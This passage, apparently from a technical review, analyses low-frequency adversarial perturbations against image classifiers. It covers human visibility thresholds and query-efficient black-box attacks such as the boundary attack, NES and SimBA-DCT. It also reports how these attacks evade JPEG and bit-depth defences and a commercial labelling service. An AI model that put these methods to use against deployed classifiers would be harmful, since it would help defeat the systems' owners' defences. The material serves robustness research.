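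Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequencies is mostly a by-product of learning more human-like representations, and explains little of the gain in robustness. So although a heat map or a perturbation spectrum can show a defender where a model is sensitive, moving that sensitivity to another frequency band does not necessarily make the model harder to fool. They measured robustness with attacks that could use every frequency, so their results do not show whether a network trained to favour low frequencies becomes easier or harder to fool with a purely low-frequency perturbation.

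## The argument that low-frequency changes are hard to see

Low-frequency perturbations can fool classifiers, but that leaves open whether people notice them. The argument that they don't combines four claims, which different researchers make for different reasons:

- People are less sensitive to slow variations in brightness than to variations at middle frequencies.
- Smooth changes can pass for shadows or lighting, so an attacker can afford to make them larger.
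- Fine noise is easy to tell apart from the image underneath.
- With a limited number of queries, a search among low frequencies ends with a smaller change.

Only the claim about sensitivity directly concerns what the eye can detect. It comes from vision science, where researchers have measured the eye's sensitivity for decades.

### Human sensitivity to faint patterns

The *contrast sensitivity function* comes from detection experiments. A participant looks at a uniform screen where a faint grating (a row of blurred light and dark bars) may appear. The experimenter finds the lowest contrast at which the participant can see the grating, then repeats the test with wider and narrower bars.

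People are most sensitive to still patterns of light and dark at middle frequencies. Campbell and Robson's measurements in the 1960s peaked at 3 cycles per degree, according to *Edges and gradients in lightness illusions*. *Beauty and the beholder* puts the population average near 4, with individual peaks between 2 and 6. The argument is therefore right that sensitivity falls towards low frequencies, but *Beauty and the beholder* describes this drop as gentler than the one towards high frequencies.

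There is little data on the most gradual changes. Campbell and Robson's measurements had a practical lower limit of 0.1 cycles per degree, where a single cycle spans 10 degrees. A fade from one side of a 224-pixel image to the other has an even lower frequency, about 0.07 cycles per degree on a screen 60 cm away.

In *castleCSF*, Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024) fitted one model of sensitivity to measurements from 18 studies. They attribute the drop in sensitivity at low frequencies to lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring parts of the visual system suppress each other's responses. This inhibition is much weaker for colour, so sensitivity to a pattern that varies only in colour stays roughly level as the frequency falls.

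This objection is serious because most attacks on colour images change colour. Guo and colleagues, for example, sample the noise for the red, green and blue channels independently, which produces slow drifts in tint as well as in brightness. The drop in sensitivity at low frequencies does little to hide the tints. Deng and Karam noticed that their own low-frequency perturbations showed up mainly as patches of wrong colour.

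Lateral inhibition is also weak when a low-frequency pattern flickers, so a viewer who flips between the original image and the altered one may spot a change that they would miss in a still image. Sensitivity declines away from the centre of gaze, but more slowly for low frequencies than for high ones, so a broad change can remain visible in the corner of the eye when fine noise does not.

Textbooks often illustrate the sensitivity curve with the Campbell–Robson chart, a grating whose bars narrow from left to right and fade from bottom to top. The line where the bars seem to vanish is supposed to trace the reader's own curve. Tardif, Watson and colleagues (2021), in *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart*, tested this on 96 adults and 74 children and found that the line does not trace their curves, so a quick look at the chart can't replace a measurement.

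Even a proper measurement uses an unusually easy task, because the background is blank and the participant knows that a pattern may appear. Ashraf and colleagues note that the function covers only a limited class of artificial patterns, although more complete models of vision build on it.

### A visibility threshold for each cosine wave

Engineers working on image compression needed to know how visible each wave of the cosine transform is. Peterson and colleagues measured visibility thresholds for the waves in JPEG's 8-by-8 blocks at one viewing distance. Ahumada and Peterson then fitted a formula that extends the results to other distances and screens. Deng and Karam use this formula to limit their perturbations.

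The formula starts from the wave's spatial frequency on the viewer's retina. For the wave with indices $j$ and $k$, on a screen where each pixel covers 0.0303 degrees,

$$F_{j,k}=\frac{\sqrt{j^2+k^2}}{2\times 8\times 0.0303}\approx 2.06\sqrt{j^2+k^2}\ \text{ cycles per degree}.$$

The luminance threshold $T_{j,k}$, which is the smallest visible change in the light coming from the screen, is then

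$$\log_{10}T_{j,k}=\log_{10}\frac{T_{\min}}{0.7+0.3\cos^2\theta_{j,k}}+K\big(\log_{10}F_{j,k}-\log_{10}F_{\min}\big)^2.$$

The squared term makes the threshold rise on both sides of $F_{\min}$, the frequency at which people are most sensitive. $K$ sets how steeply it rises, and $T_{\min}$ is the lowest threshold. The angle $\theta$ is zero for purely horizontal or vertical waves and 90 degrees when $j=k$. A wave that varies in both directions is the sum of two gratings tilted opposite ways. The eye combines these imperfectly, so the term with $\theta$ raises the threshold by up to 43%.

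The other three quantities depend on the brightness $L$ of the background, in candelas per square metre. For all but dark backgrounds,

$$T_{\min}=\frac{L}{94.7},\qquad F_{\min}=6.78\Big(\frac{L}{300}\Big)^{0.182},\qquad K=3.125\Big(\frac{L}{300}\Big)^{0.0706},$$

with $F_{\min}$ and $K$ constant above 300. Deng and Karam assume a screen with a maximum of 175 and evaluate the formula at mid-grey, about 88. This gives a most visible frequency of 5.4 cycles per degree and a lowest threshold of 0.93 candelas per square metre. That is a contrast of about 1%, or 1.35 grey levels if brightness is proportional to pixel value.

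An attack on the cosine weights needs a threshold for each weight, not for luminance. Deng and Karam convert one to the other with

$$t_{j,k}=\frac{255\,T_{j,k}}{2\,N_jN_k\,(L_{\max}-L_{\min})},$$

where $L_{\max}$ and $L_{\min}$ are the brightest and darkest levels of the screen. They then double the result, which cancels the 2 in the denominator. The table gives some of their doubled thresholds, next to the step sizes in JPEG's default table for brightness.

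| Indices | Cycles per degree | Doubled threshold for the weight | Peak change, in grey levels | JPEG step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 34.6 | 4.3 | 16 |
| (0,1) | 2.1 | 24.5 | 4.3 | 11 |
| (0,2) | 4.1 | 8.4 | 1.5 | 10 |
| (0,3) | 6.2 | 7.8 | 1.4 | 16 |
| (1,3) | 6.5 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 19 |
| (0,7) | 14.4 | 25.2 | 4.5 | 61 |
| (7,7) | 20.4 | 68.8 | 17.2 | 99 |

Middle frequencies are the most visible, and the fastest diagonal wave is by far the least visible. The slowest horizontal wave is about as hard to see as the fastest horizontal one. On these figures, an attacker who wants to hide a change should avoid middle frequencies and would do best with high diagonal ones.

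Part of the difference between the weights comes from the factors $N_j$ rather than from the eye. For blocks of 8 pixels, $N_0=\sqrt{1/8}\approx0.354$ and every other $N_j$ is 0.5, so a weight of 1 produces a wave with a peak of about 0.25 when neither index is zero, 0.177 when one is zero and 0.125 when both are. A wave with one zero index needs a weight 1.41 times as large as a wave with none to reach the same peak. The threshold at (0,1) is therefore 3.9 times the threshold at (1,3) when measured by weight, but 2.7 times when measured by peak change in brightness. Weights are still the right basis for comparing perturbations of equal Euclidean norm, because the transform preserves that norm.

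The formula has no value at zero frequency, so for the flat wave Deng and Karam reuse the luminance threshold of the wave with the next-lowest frequency.

The formula may also exaggerate how hard slow waves are to see. Its curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so a wave at half the most visible frequency has the same threshold as one at twice that frequency. In Ashraf and colleagues' curve, sensitivity to still brightness patterns instead levels off at low frequencies. They also found that larger patterns are easier to detect, up to a limiting area that is greatest for low frequencies. In an 8-by-8 block, the slowest wave completes only half a cycle in a square about a quarter of a degree wide. A low-frequency perturbation can repeat the same wave across the whole image, which probably makes it easier to see than the block threshold suggests.

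Deng and Karam write that people easily perceive low-frequency perturbations, even small ones. The slowest waves have high thresholds in their matrix, but their low band contains every wave whose two indices add up to 3 or less. That includes (0,3) and (1,2), which are among the most visible waves. Their statement fits that band but may not hold for one that stops at 2 cycles per degree.

### The same cut-off at different viewing distances

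A cut-off defined relative to the image, such as $r=1/8$, does not determine what a viewer sees. The calculation below applies Deng and Karam's constants to the cut-offs used by Guo et al. and Sharma et al. It does not appear in any of their papers.

At 0.0303 degrees per pixel, a 224-pixel image spans 6.79 degrees. Keeping 28 of its 224 frequencies sets the cut-off at 14 cycles per image, or 2.1 cycles per degree. A 299-pixel image spans 9.06 degrees, and keeping 128 of its frequencies sets the cut-off at 64 cycles per image, or 7.1 cycles per degree. At twice the viewing distance, each pixel covers about half the angle, so both cut-offs in cycles per degree about double.

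| Frequencies kept | Viewing distance | Cut-off, in cycles per degree | Threshold at the cut-off, as a multiple of the lowest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 of 224 | 60 cm | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 28 of 224 | 120 cm | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| 128 of 299 | 60 cm | 7.1 | 1.1 |
| 128 of 299 | 120 cm | 14.1 | 3.1 |

The last column is for horizontal waves. Diagonal waves in the same square of weights reach frequencies 1.41 times as high.

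The band that Sharma and colleagues used includes the most visible frequency, 5.4 cycles per degree, at both distances. The high threshold in the last row applies only to the edge of the band, so waves inside the band can still be easy to see. At 60 cm, the whole band at $r=1/8$ is below the most visible frequency. At 120 cm, its fastest diagonal waves slightly exceed that frequency, and its fastest horizontal waves are only a little harder to see than waves at that frequency. At about 1.6 metres, the fastest horizontal waves reach it too.

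A perturbation at $r=1/8$ that people cannot see on a desktop monitor may become visible when they step back, whereas fine noise fades with distance. Shrinking the image to a thumbnail has a similar effect. An attacker rarely controls the viewing distance or whether somebody shrinks the image.

The calculation makes it plausible that both groups described their own images correctly. The white-box perturbations that Guo and colleagues made at $r=1/8$ had a root-mean-square size of 2.1 grey levels. By the formula, a single block wave at 2.1 cycles per degree becomes visible at about 3.1 levels, so a change of 2.1 levels spread over many waves could well go unnoticed at 60 cm. At 4.1 cycles per degree, the threshold is only about 1 level.

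### JPEG's coarse treatment of fine detail

JPEG compression saves space by rounding the weight of each frequency in an image, and it generally rounds high frequencies more coarsely than low ones. In the default table for brightness, the rounding steps range from 10 near the low-frequency corner to 121 among the high frequencies. People usually accept the resulting images, which suggests that errors in fine detail are the hardest to see.

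Guo and colleagues instead cite JPEG to support their prediction that classifiers respond strongly to low frequencies. But if low frequencies also carry the content that people recognise, JPEG is a poor reason to expect people to overlook changes to them.

JPEG's default table rounds the weight at (0,1) to steps of 11, which moves it by at most 5.5. This is far below the doubled threshold of 24.5, so the table preserves this wave much more precisely than the formula requires. The table is therefore not proof that slow changes are the most visible.

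One possible reason appears in *A visual detection model for DCT coefficient quantization* (1993), where Ahumada, Watson and Peterson revised the threshold formula. They acknowledge that a curve with a peak in the middle describes brightness vision more accurately, but they use one that stays flat below the peak so that an encoder can't leave large errors at low frequencies, which would become visible when the viewer moved back. They also set the quantization step to twice the threshold, because rounding is never off by more than half a step.

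The table they compute for one typical screen therefore has a step of only 11 at (0,1), the same as JPEG's default, and 77 at (7,7). JPEG's designers may have had other reasons for their numbers, and Ahumada and colleagues say that the defaults were for a particular viewing situation. Still, compressed images have to look acceptable at every likely viewing distance. If an attacker also needs a change to stay hidden at all those distances, the flat curve gives low-frequency changes no advantage over middle-frequency ones.

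### Smooth changes that pass for lighting

Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2019) make the claim about shadows most clearly in *SmoothFool*, which presents a method for finding smooth perturbations. They write that an attacker can disguise a smooth perturbation as a natural phenomenon such as a shadow, and can then make it considerably larger because "imperceptibility is less important".

This argument is somewhat convincing when the viewer has no original for comparison. Photographs contain shadows, glare and uneven exposure, so the viewer cannot know how bright the left side of a wall should be. Fine coloured noise has fewer ordinary causes, though a viewer may mistake it for sensor grain or bad compression.

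A smooth perturbation may not look like a real shadow. Real shadows have causes in the scene, usually follow the shapes of objects, and darken a surface without changing its colour much. An attack that optimises each colour channel to change a classifier's output does not enforce these properties. Very smooth perturbations can tint the whole picture, which looks more like a wrong colour setting on a camera than a shadow. On CIFAR-10, Dabouei and colleagues found that adding a suitable, nearly constant value to each colour channel fooled a classifier on half of the images.

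They also make the stronger claim that smooth perturbations are less perceptible than noisy ones and so can be larger. They support it with example images rather than viewers' judgements. The claim about shadows does not depend on it, because a shadow can be obvious without arousing suspicion.

### Fine noise is easy to separate, but for whom?

Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, write that high-frequency patterns are easy to identify and separate from the original image. In context, the sentence is about defences, though on its own it seems to be about human eyes. They add that image transformations often weaken such patterns, and that most winning defences in the 2017 competition relied on filtering or transforming the image.

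The argument starts from the fact that neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours. A perturbation that changes each pixel independently therefore produces an image unlike natural ones, and a program can exploit that difference even when the noise is too faint for anyone to see. Conversely, a filter may leave a slow gradient untouched even though every viewer can see it.

So this claim is a reason to use low frequencies against a filter, but it provides very little evidence about visibility. Showing that low-frequency changes are harder for people to see would require evidence that people notice fine noise more readily than smooth changes of the same size. The threshold formula predicts that people notice the finest diagonal patterns less readily than smooth changes.

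### Smaller changes from the same number of queries

A query attack often starts with a large perturbation and uses the model's outputs to shrink it. If low-frequency patterns succeed more often, the attack shrinks the perturbation further before it runs out of queries. The smaller perturbation may be less visible even if low frequencies are no harder to see than others.

Brunner and colleagues found direct evidence that low-frequency perturbations are smaller. In a 2018 competition with 64-by-64-pixel images and 1,000 queries per image, they replaced independent random noise with Perlin noise, a smooth random texture from computer graphics, and tested it against the competition's five best defended models. With simple random guessing and no chosen target label, the median Euclidean distance from the original image fell from 11.15 to 4.28. With a stronger attack that aimed for chosen labels,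 it fell from 20.2 to 15.1.

All of these changes are large. If the distances are on a 0-to-1 scale, as in the ImageNet tests by Brunner and colleagues, the smallest corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 10 grey levels and the largest to about 46. The low-frequency search made the changes smaller but probably left most of them visible.

The attacker also needs the reduction in size to outweigh any increase in visibility per unit of size. Deng and Karam's thresholds allow a rough calculation of how large that reduction might need to be. Independent noise spreads its squared size evenly over the 64 waves of a block, so noise with a root-mean-square size of 6.3 levels gives each wave a typical weight of 6.3, which just reaches the doubled threshold of the most visible wave. A perturbation made only of the (0,1) wave reaches its own threshold at 3.1 levels, even though its frequency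 is less visible, because all of its size is in one wave.

By that comparison, the low-frequency change has to be about half as large to be equally hard to see. The reduction by a factor of 2.6 with random guessing would be enough, but the reduction by a factor of 1.3 with the stronger attack would not. Real low-frequency perturbations use many waves, which makes the required reduction smaller. The calculation also treats each wave separately, although people can detect a combination of waves that are too faint to see individually. It still shows that a smaller norm does not by itself prove that a change is less visible.

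This advantage also depends on the attacker's access to the model. When the attacker has full gradients, as in the white-box attacks of Guo and colleagues, the unrestricted search finds the smaller perturbation. The argument from queries then no longer applies, and low-frequency perturbations could be harder to see only if people are less sensitive to low frequencies.

### How the photograph hides a change

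Sensitivity curves assume a blank background, but a photograph can hide a pattern that would be visible on grey. In Watson, in *Visually optimal DCT quantization matrices for individual images*, this *contrast masking* is strongest when the pattern and the image content share the same frequency, orientation and place. Watson estimates the raised threshold with

$$t'=\max\big(t,\ |c|^{w}\,t^{1-w}\big),$$

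where $t$ is the threshold on a plain background, $c$ is the photograph's own weight for that wave in that block, and $w$ is typically about 0.7. If the photograph's weight is 10 times the plain threshold, the raised threshold is 5 times the plain one. If it is 100 times, the raised threshold is 25 times the plain one.

Photographs have most of their content at low frequencies, which under this rule helps to hide low-frequency changes, but only where the content is in the same place as the change. A clear sky or a painted wall contains little except its average brightness, which the rule leaves out, so there is almost nothing to hide a slow wave that crosses it. Texture such as gravel or grass has plenty of content at high frequencies, so it hides fine noise better than a gradual change in shade.

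*GreedyFool* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the effect with squares of 3 by 3 pixels changed by 100 grey levels. The squares stand out in a smooth part of the example photograph and are hard to find in a textured part. This is one demonstration with a fine pattern, but an attacker can exploit the effect by changing only pixels in textured areas. A low-frequency attack has much less freedom to do so. At $r=1/8$ the fastest horizontal wave takes about 8 pixels to go from light to dark, so the perturbation cannot stop sharply at the edge of a small textured patch.

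Visibility also depends on the brightness of the background. Watson scales the thresholds in a block in proportion to its average brightness to the power 0.649, so a block twice as bright as the image's average has thresholds about 1.6 times as high. For individual pixels, Liu and colleagues set the threshold at 3 grey levels against mid-grey, 6 against white and 20 against black. Neither rule distinguishes low-frequency changes from high-frequency ones, but both imply that under a uniform norm bound, the same change can be invisible in one part of an image and visible in another.

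Repeating a pattern across an image makes it easier to see. Watson notes that errors can be visible together even when each is below its own threshold, because the visual system pools errors over places and frequencies. Ahumada and colleagues estimate that the threshold for a wave falls with the fourth root of the number of blocks that contain it, so people can see a wave that appears in 256 blocks at about a quarter of the amplitude they would need in one. This applies to both widespread noise and low-frequency patterns.

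### Above the threshold, frequency matters less

The sensitivity curve describes the boundary between seeing a pattern and not seeing it, but it is much less useful for predicting how strong a clearly visible pattern looks. In 1975 Georgeson and Sullivan reported that clearly visible gratings of equal contrast look about equally strong at different frequencies, even though their detection thresholds differ greatly. Vision scientists call this *contrast constancy*.

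*Unaltered Perception of Suprathreshold Contrast in Early Glaucoma Despite Sensitivity Loss* (2020) found the same in people with healthy vision, who perceived clearly visible contrast almost accurately whatever the spatial frequency. Glaucoma patients needed more contrast to detect a pattern in the damaged parts of their visual field, but clearly visible patterns looked about as strong to them as to the healthy participants. The match was closest at the higher of the contrasts tested. Reduced sensitivity therefore does not necessarily make a visible pattern look weaker.

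This makes the claim about sensitivity hard to combine with the claim about shadows. An attacker who makes a smooth perturbation larger because it resembles lighting may push it well above the visibility threshold, where the lower sensitivity to slow waves no longer helps hide it. By Deng and Karam's figures, a single wave at 2.1 cycles per degree becomes visible at a peak change of 4.3 levels. The common bound of 16 levels is nearly four times that, and the 32 levels that Sharma and colleagues allowed for targeted attacks is more than seven times.

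Contrast constancy also removes the advantage of very high frequencies. Fine noise that is strong enough to see clearly can look as strong as a slow gradient of the same contrast. For large perturbations, visibility thresholds poorly predict which pattern a viewer would find more disturbing. That depends more on what the pattern looks like and whether it seems to belong in the scene.

### Imperceptible, inconspicuous and label-preserving

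A change is *imperceptible* if viewers do not detect it under stated conditions, for example when they see the original and the altered image side by side. It is *inconspicuous* if they see it but find nothing suspicious about it. It is *label-preserving* if they still name the same object. An imperceptible change also has the other two properties, at least for the same viewers and conditions, but an inconspicuous or label-preserving change can still be easy to see.

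Guo and colleagues count an altered image as imperceptibly different from the original when a distance such as the mean squared error is below a small bound. They also describe the perturbations in their example images as imperceptible, but they report no test on viewers. A small enough bound guarantees that the change is invisible, but how small it must be depends on the frequencies, the photograph and the screen.

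Brunner and colleagues are more careful about one of their images. After 346 queries, their attack made Google's commercial image-labelling service label a photograph of a person as a bear. They describe the perturbation as still visible but small enough to fool an unsuspecting person. They are claiming that the change is inconspicuous, and the sensitivity curve has little bearing on that.

Dabouei and colleagues criticise an earlier attack that shifts the colours of a whole image at random, because it can fail even to preserve the label, producing blue apples or red lemons. In their view, these no longer count as adversarial examples, since the change has destroyed evidence of what the object is. If a classifier mislabels a red lemon, a person might make the same mistake.

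Which property an attacker needs depends on who will look at the image. If nobody compares it with the original, a change that looks like a shadow may be enough, even though a viewer would notice it immediately with the two images side by side. If a program filters uploads and no person sees them, the change may not need to be inconspicuous.

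## Searching low frequencies by querying the model

An attacker who can only submit images and read the outputs has no gradient to follow and must use queries to find useful directions. Measuring the whole gradient this way takes very many queries. An early query attack needs two per pixel value for every step, or 301,056 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *GSBA^K*). Google's image-labelling service charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019, *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*), so a single step would have cost about $450.

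Practical attacks try far fewer random directions and accept a rough estimate. Choosing those directions from the low-frequency subspace can improve the estimate, but only under a condition that a short calculation shows.

### When a smaller search space saves queries

Suppose the model returns scores, so the attacker can compute the loss for any image they submit. Let $g$ be the unknown gradient of the loss. The attacker draws $q$ random directions $u_1,\dots,u_q$ from a space of $n$ dimensions, giving each of its perpendicular axes an independent standard normal weight. A small step $\sigma u_i$ changes the loss by about $\sigma\,(g\cdot u_i)$, so one query per direction reveals $g\cdot u_i$. The natural estimate of the gradient is

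$$\hat g=\frac1q\sum_{i=1}^{q}(g\cdot u_i)\,u_i,$$

which gives the most weight to the directions that changed the loss most.

Let $s$ be the share of the gradient's squared norm that lies inside the search space. For the full space, $n=m$ and $s=1$. Standard results for normal variables give

$$\mathbb E[\hat g\cdot g]=s\|g\|_2^2,\qquad \mathbb E\|\hat g\|_2^2=s\|g\|_2^2\Big(1+\frac{n+1}{q}\Big).$$

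A step of fixed length along $\hat g$ raises the loss in proportion to the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between $\hat g$ and $g$. Combining the two averages gives

$$\cos^2\theta\approx\frac{s\,q}{q+n+1}\approx\frac{s\,q}{n}\quad\text{when } q \text{ is much smaller than } n.$$

The same formula gives about $q/m$ for the full space. Restricting the search therefore helps when

$$s>\frac nm,$$

that is, when the subspace holds a larger share of the gradient's squared size than of the dimensions. At $r=1/8$ the share has to exceed 1/64, or about 1.6%.

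The white-box results of Guo and colleagues suggested a share of roughly 40% at that ratio. With 100 random directions, the cosine would be about 0.13 in the subspace and 0.026 in the full space, so each step in the subspace would make about five times as much progress. Reaching a cosine of 0.13 in the full space would take about 25 times as many queries.

Searching a smaller subspace reduces the number of queries only if the gradient is concentrated in that subspace. A random $n$-dimensional subspace of the full $m$-dimensional space contains, on average, a fraction $n/m$ of the gradient's squared norm, which cancels the benefit of searching fewer dimensions. Consistent with this, Sharma and colleagues found that restricting white-box attacks to high frequencies did not bring the same benefit as restricting them to low frequencies.

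The advantage also disappears with enough queries, because the restricted estimate approaches only the low-frequency part of the gradient, while the unrestricted one approaches the whole gradient. If the low-frequency share is 40%, searching the full space becomes better at about 96,000 directions per estimate, far more than any practical attack uses.

This calculation treats the loss as linear and the share as fixed, but the share varies between models and images and may change as the attack moves away from the photograph. The calculation also doesn't cover attacks that receive only the predicted label. For those, the evidence for using low frequencies comes from the random-noise experiment, in which low-frequency noise caused more errors than pixel noise of the same norm.

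The condition does not determine which subspace is best. *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (2020) describes cosine waves as particularly efficient for an attacker who has no other information. An attacker who has a surrogate model similar to the target can do better by using the directions that most strongly affect part of the surrogate.

### The boundary attack

The boundary attack needs only the winning label. It starts with a large perturbation that already fools the model and gradually shrinks it. Guo and colleagues begin with random noise and use a ten-step binary search to move towards the photograph until the label is about to change back. The attack then repeats these steps:

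1. Draw random pixel noise, scale it and add it to the current image.
2. Rescale the total perturbation so that the new image is no further from the photograph than before.
3. Query the model. If it now gives the correct label, discard the noise and draw again.
4. Move a small step towards the photograph and query the model again. Keep the new image only if the label is still wrong.

The attacker can stop at any time and still have an image that fools the model. The attack enlarges its steps when they often produce adversarial images and shrinks them when they rarely do.

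The low-frequency version draws the noise in step 1 from the low-frequency subspace. If adversarial directions are more common in that subspace, step 3 wastes fewer queries.

Guo and colleagues choose $r$ separately for each image because the easiest frequencies to attack differ between images. They start parallel runs at $r=1/4$, $1/8$, $1/16$ and $1/32$ and use Hyperband, a method for tuning settings, to stop the less successful half of the runs every 500 iterations until one ratio remains.

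When they fixed $r$ instead, the perturbation shrank quickly at higher ratios for about 2,500 iterations and then stalled. At lower ratios it shrank more slowly at first but eventually became small. This is somewhat surprising, because a smaller subspace should allow faster early progress but eventually leave a larger perturbation. The attacks were probably still far from the smallest perturbation each subspace allows. At $r=1/8$, the white-box attack had reached a mean squared error of 0.00007, far below the 0.001 that counted as success here.

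The boundary attack fools the model from the start, so it counts as successful only when the mean squared error falls below 0.001. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, this means a Euclidean norm of at most 12.27, or a typical change of about 8 grey levels. The ordinary and low-frequency versions each had up to 30,000 queries to reach this threshold in untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Among successful attacks, the ordinary version took a median of 4,020 queries and the low-frequency version took 1,128.

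Some of this saving probably comes from making fewer queries per iteration. The ordinary attack queries the model twice per iteration, once after adding noise and once after the step towards the photograph. For the low-frequency version, Guo and colleagues fixed the noise step at a large value, which removed the need for the first query. Measured in iterations, the medians are about 2,010 and 1,128, a reduction by a factor of 1.8 instead of 3.6. The one-query version may work well only with low-frequency noise, in which case using low frequencies would also account for some of the saving from dropping the query. Testing pixel noise with one query per iteration would settle this, but Guo and colleagues report no such test.

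The paper also doesn't say whether its median query count includes all the parallel runs, although it limits the total number of queries across them. Four runs of 500 iterations would use 2,000 queries before the first halving, which is more than the reported median.

The low-frequency attack reduced the number of queries by more when the perturbations had to be smaller. To reach an average perturbation norm of 6.98, it needed an average of 2,926 queries, while the ordinary attack needed 14,217.

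Guo and colleagues also attacked Google's image-labelling service with a photograph of a dog. The low-frequency version of the attack replaced the top label, "dog breed", with "close-up" while staying within the error limit. They describe the change as fairly unobtrusive after 1,000 queries. The ordinary version had not found a small enough perturbation after 8,000. They show this for only one photograph, so the result doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds.

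### Natural evolution strategies

Natural evolution strategies (NES) are a general method for optimising a function from its values alone. As an attack, the method needs a score for the target label. It estimates a gradient in almost the same way as in the calculation above:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{b\,\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\mathcal L(z+\eta_i)\,\eta_i.$$

Here $z$ is the current image, $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_b$ are random noise patterns with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\mathcal L$ is a loss that falls as the target label becomes more likely. The attacker moves the image in the direction opposite the estimated gradient, clips every change to the norm bound and repeats. The low-frequency version differs only in drawing the noise patterns from the low-frequency subspace.

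Guo and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 0.001 and the maximum-norm bound to 0.03, or about 8 grey levels. They found that NES was not very sensitive to $r$, so they used 1/2 for every image instead of running Hyperband. On ResNet-50, with a random target label and at most 100,000 queries, the results were:

| | All frequencies | $r=1/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Median queries | 22,389 | 12,444 |
| Average queries | 31,879 | 17,558 |
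| Success rate | 94.7% | 98.6% |
| Average Euclidean norm | 6.85 | 6.92 |

This comparison isolates the effect of the noise better than the one for the boundary attack, because the two versions differ only in the noise. The medians include only successful attacks, and the low-frequency version succeeded on more images. If those extra images were difficult to attack, the medians slightly understate the reduction in queries.

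The 1.8-fold drop in the median number of queries is also plausible. At $r=1/2$ the subspace has a quarter of the dimensions, so restricting the search to it can at most double the cosine, even if the subspace contains the whole gradient.

However, this subspace includes waves of up to 55.5 cycles per image along each axis, so it is not very low-frequency. On the screen that Deng and Karam assumed, that limit is about 8 cycles per degree, so the subspace includes the frequencies that people see best. The final perturbations were also no smaller than the ordinary ones. Restricting the search to this subspace reduced the number of queries, but the experiment gives little reason to expect a less visible change.

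### Attacks through JPEG compression and coarser pixel values

Guo and colleagues predicted that low-frequency perturbations survive preprocessing. To test this, they ran both versions of the boundary attack on a ResNet-50 whose input was first either compressed as a JPEG at quality 75 or reduced to 3 bits per colour value, which leaves eight levels per channel. They used only photographs that the model labelled correctly after preprocessing, and the attacker didn't know which step the defender had chosen.

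The ordinary attack made no progress against either defence. The low-frequency attack reduced the average mean squared error to about 0.001 after 30,000 queries. It was much faster against the undefended model, where it needed fewer than 3,000 queries to match what the ordinary attack achieved in 30,000. Because the average against the defences was still about 0.001, some images probably missed the success criterion, and Guo and colleagues show one on which both attacks failed.

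The JPEG result fits the frequency explanation. Compression rounds away much of the fine noise that the ordinary attack adds at each step, so the attacker learns little from the model's output about whether the step helped.

Reducing the bit depth rounds each pixel separately, so it does not act as a low-pass filter. With eight levels, the allowed values are about 36 apart on the 0–255 scale, and a small change has no effect unless it pushes a pixel past a rounding threshold. A smooth perturbation can push many neighbouring pixels in the same direction, which may preserve more of its effect.

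The step size could also explain part of the difference. When most candidates fail, the ordinary attack shrinks its noise step, which makes the noise even easier to round away. The low-frequency attack used a large, fixed noise step. The tests show that it works against both defences, but they don't separate the effect of frequency from that of the fixed step.

### One cosine wave at a time

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) simplified the search further. Their Simple Black-box Attack (SimBA) uses a list of perpendicular directions of length 1 and needs the model's confidence in the correct label. The attacker picks a random unused direction from the list, moves the image by $\epsilon_s$ along it, and checks whether the confidence falls. If it doesn't, they subtract the same step from the original image instead. If neither lowers the confidence, they drop the direction.

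In the ordinary version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. The low-frequency version, SimBA-DCT, uses one cosine wave at a time. It starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adds the next 1/32 whenever it has tried them all, so on difficult images it gradually moves to higher frequencies.

Because the directions are perpendicular, their squared lengths add up. After $T$ steps,

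$$\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt{T}\,\epsilon_s.$$

Guo, Gardner and colleagues used a step size of 0.2, so 400 steps give a perturbation with a norm of at most 4, or about 2.6 grey levels on average across a 224×224-pixel image. Halving the step size allows four times as many steps for the same maximum norm.

They compared random directions on ResNet-50. Adding or subtracting a low-frequency wave lowered the confidence for 98% of the waves, compared with 73% of the single-pixel directions. The average fall was also steeper for waves. These are the results for 1,000 ImageNet photographs:

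| Attack | Median queries | Average queries | Average norm | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, pixels | 944 | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| Untargeted, waves | 582 | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |
| Targeted, pixels | 7,038 | 7,899 | 9.53 | 100% |
| Targeted, waves | 4,854 | 8,824 | 7.04 | 96.5% |

The paper's text gives 1,232 instead of 1,283 for the untargeted average, a difference too small to matter. The median number of queries is lower for low frequencies in both settings, but the targeted average is lower for pixels. Low-frequency waves need fewer queries on a typical image but many more on a few difficult ones. The text reports that in the targeted test, the low-frequency version still failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on every image. Guo, Gardner and colleagues suggest choosing the frequency range separately for each image,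 as the boundary attack already did.

On CIFAR-10, searching low frequencies didn't reduce the number of queries. The median was 297 with pixels and 312 with waves, and the waves also produced slightly larger perturbations. The researchers attribute this to the small images. If the attack again kept an eighth of the frequencies along each axis, it started with only 48 waves and had to add higher-frequency ones almost immediately. The calculation above assumes far fewer directions than dimensions, so it doesn't apply in that case. The result also agrees with Maiya and colleagues' finding that ordinary CIFAR-10 models are most sensitive to high frequencies.

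The pixel and wave versions of the attack differ in how widely they spread the change as well as in its frequency, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of frequency. A step in the pixel version changes one colour value by 51 grey levels, while a step along a typical wave changes every value in a channel by less than half a level. Running the same attack with high-frequency waves would separate the two effects, but the paper reports no such test.

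An attack's success can depend more on what the model returns than on which frequencies the attack searches. Guo, Gardner and colleagues tried to remove the top three labels that Google's service gave to each of 50 photographs. SimBA, which uses confidence scores, succeeded on about 70% of the photographs within 5,000 queries, while the low-frequency boundary attack, which uses only labels, succeeded on 25%.

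Average query counts also depend heavily on when an attack stops. Guo, Gardner and colleagues list the low-frequency boundary attack at 30,000 queries, its entire budget, for an average norm of 6.34. The 2018 paper lists it at 2,926 queries for a norm of 6.98.
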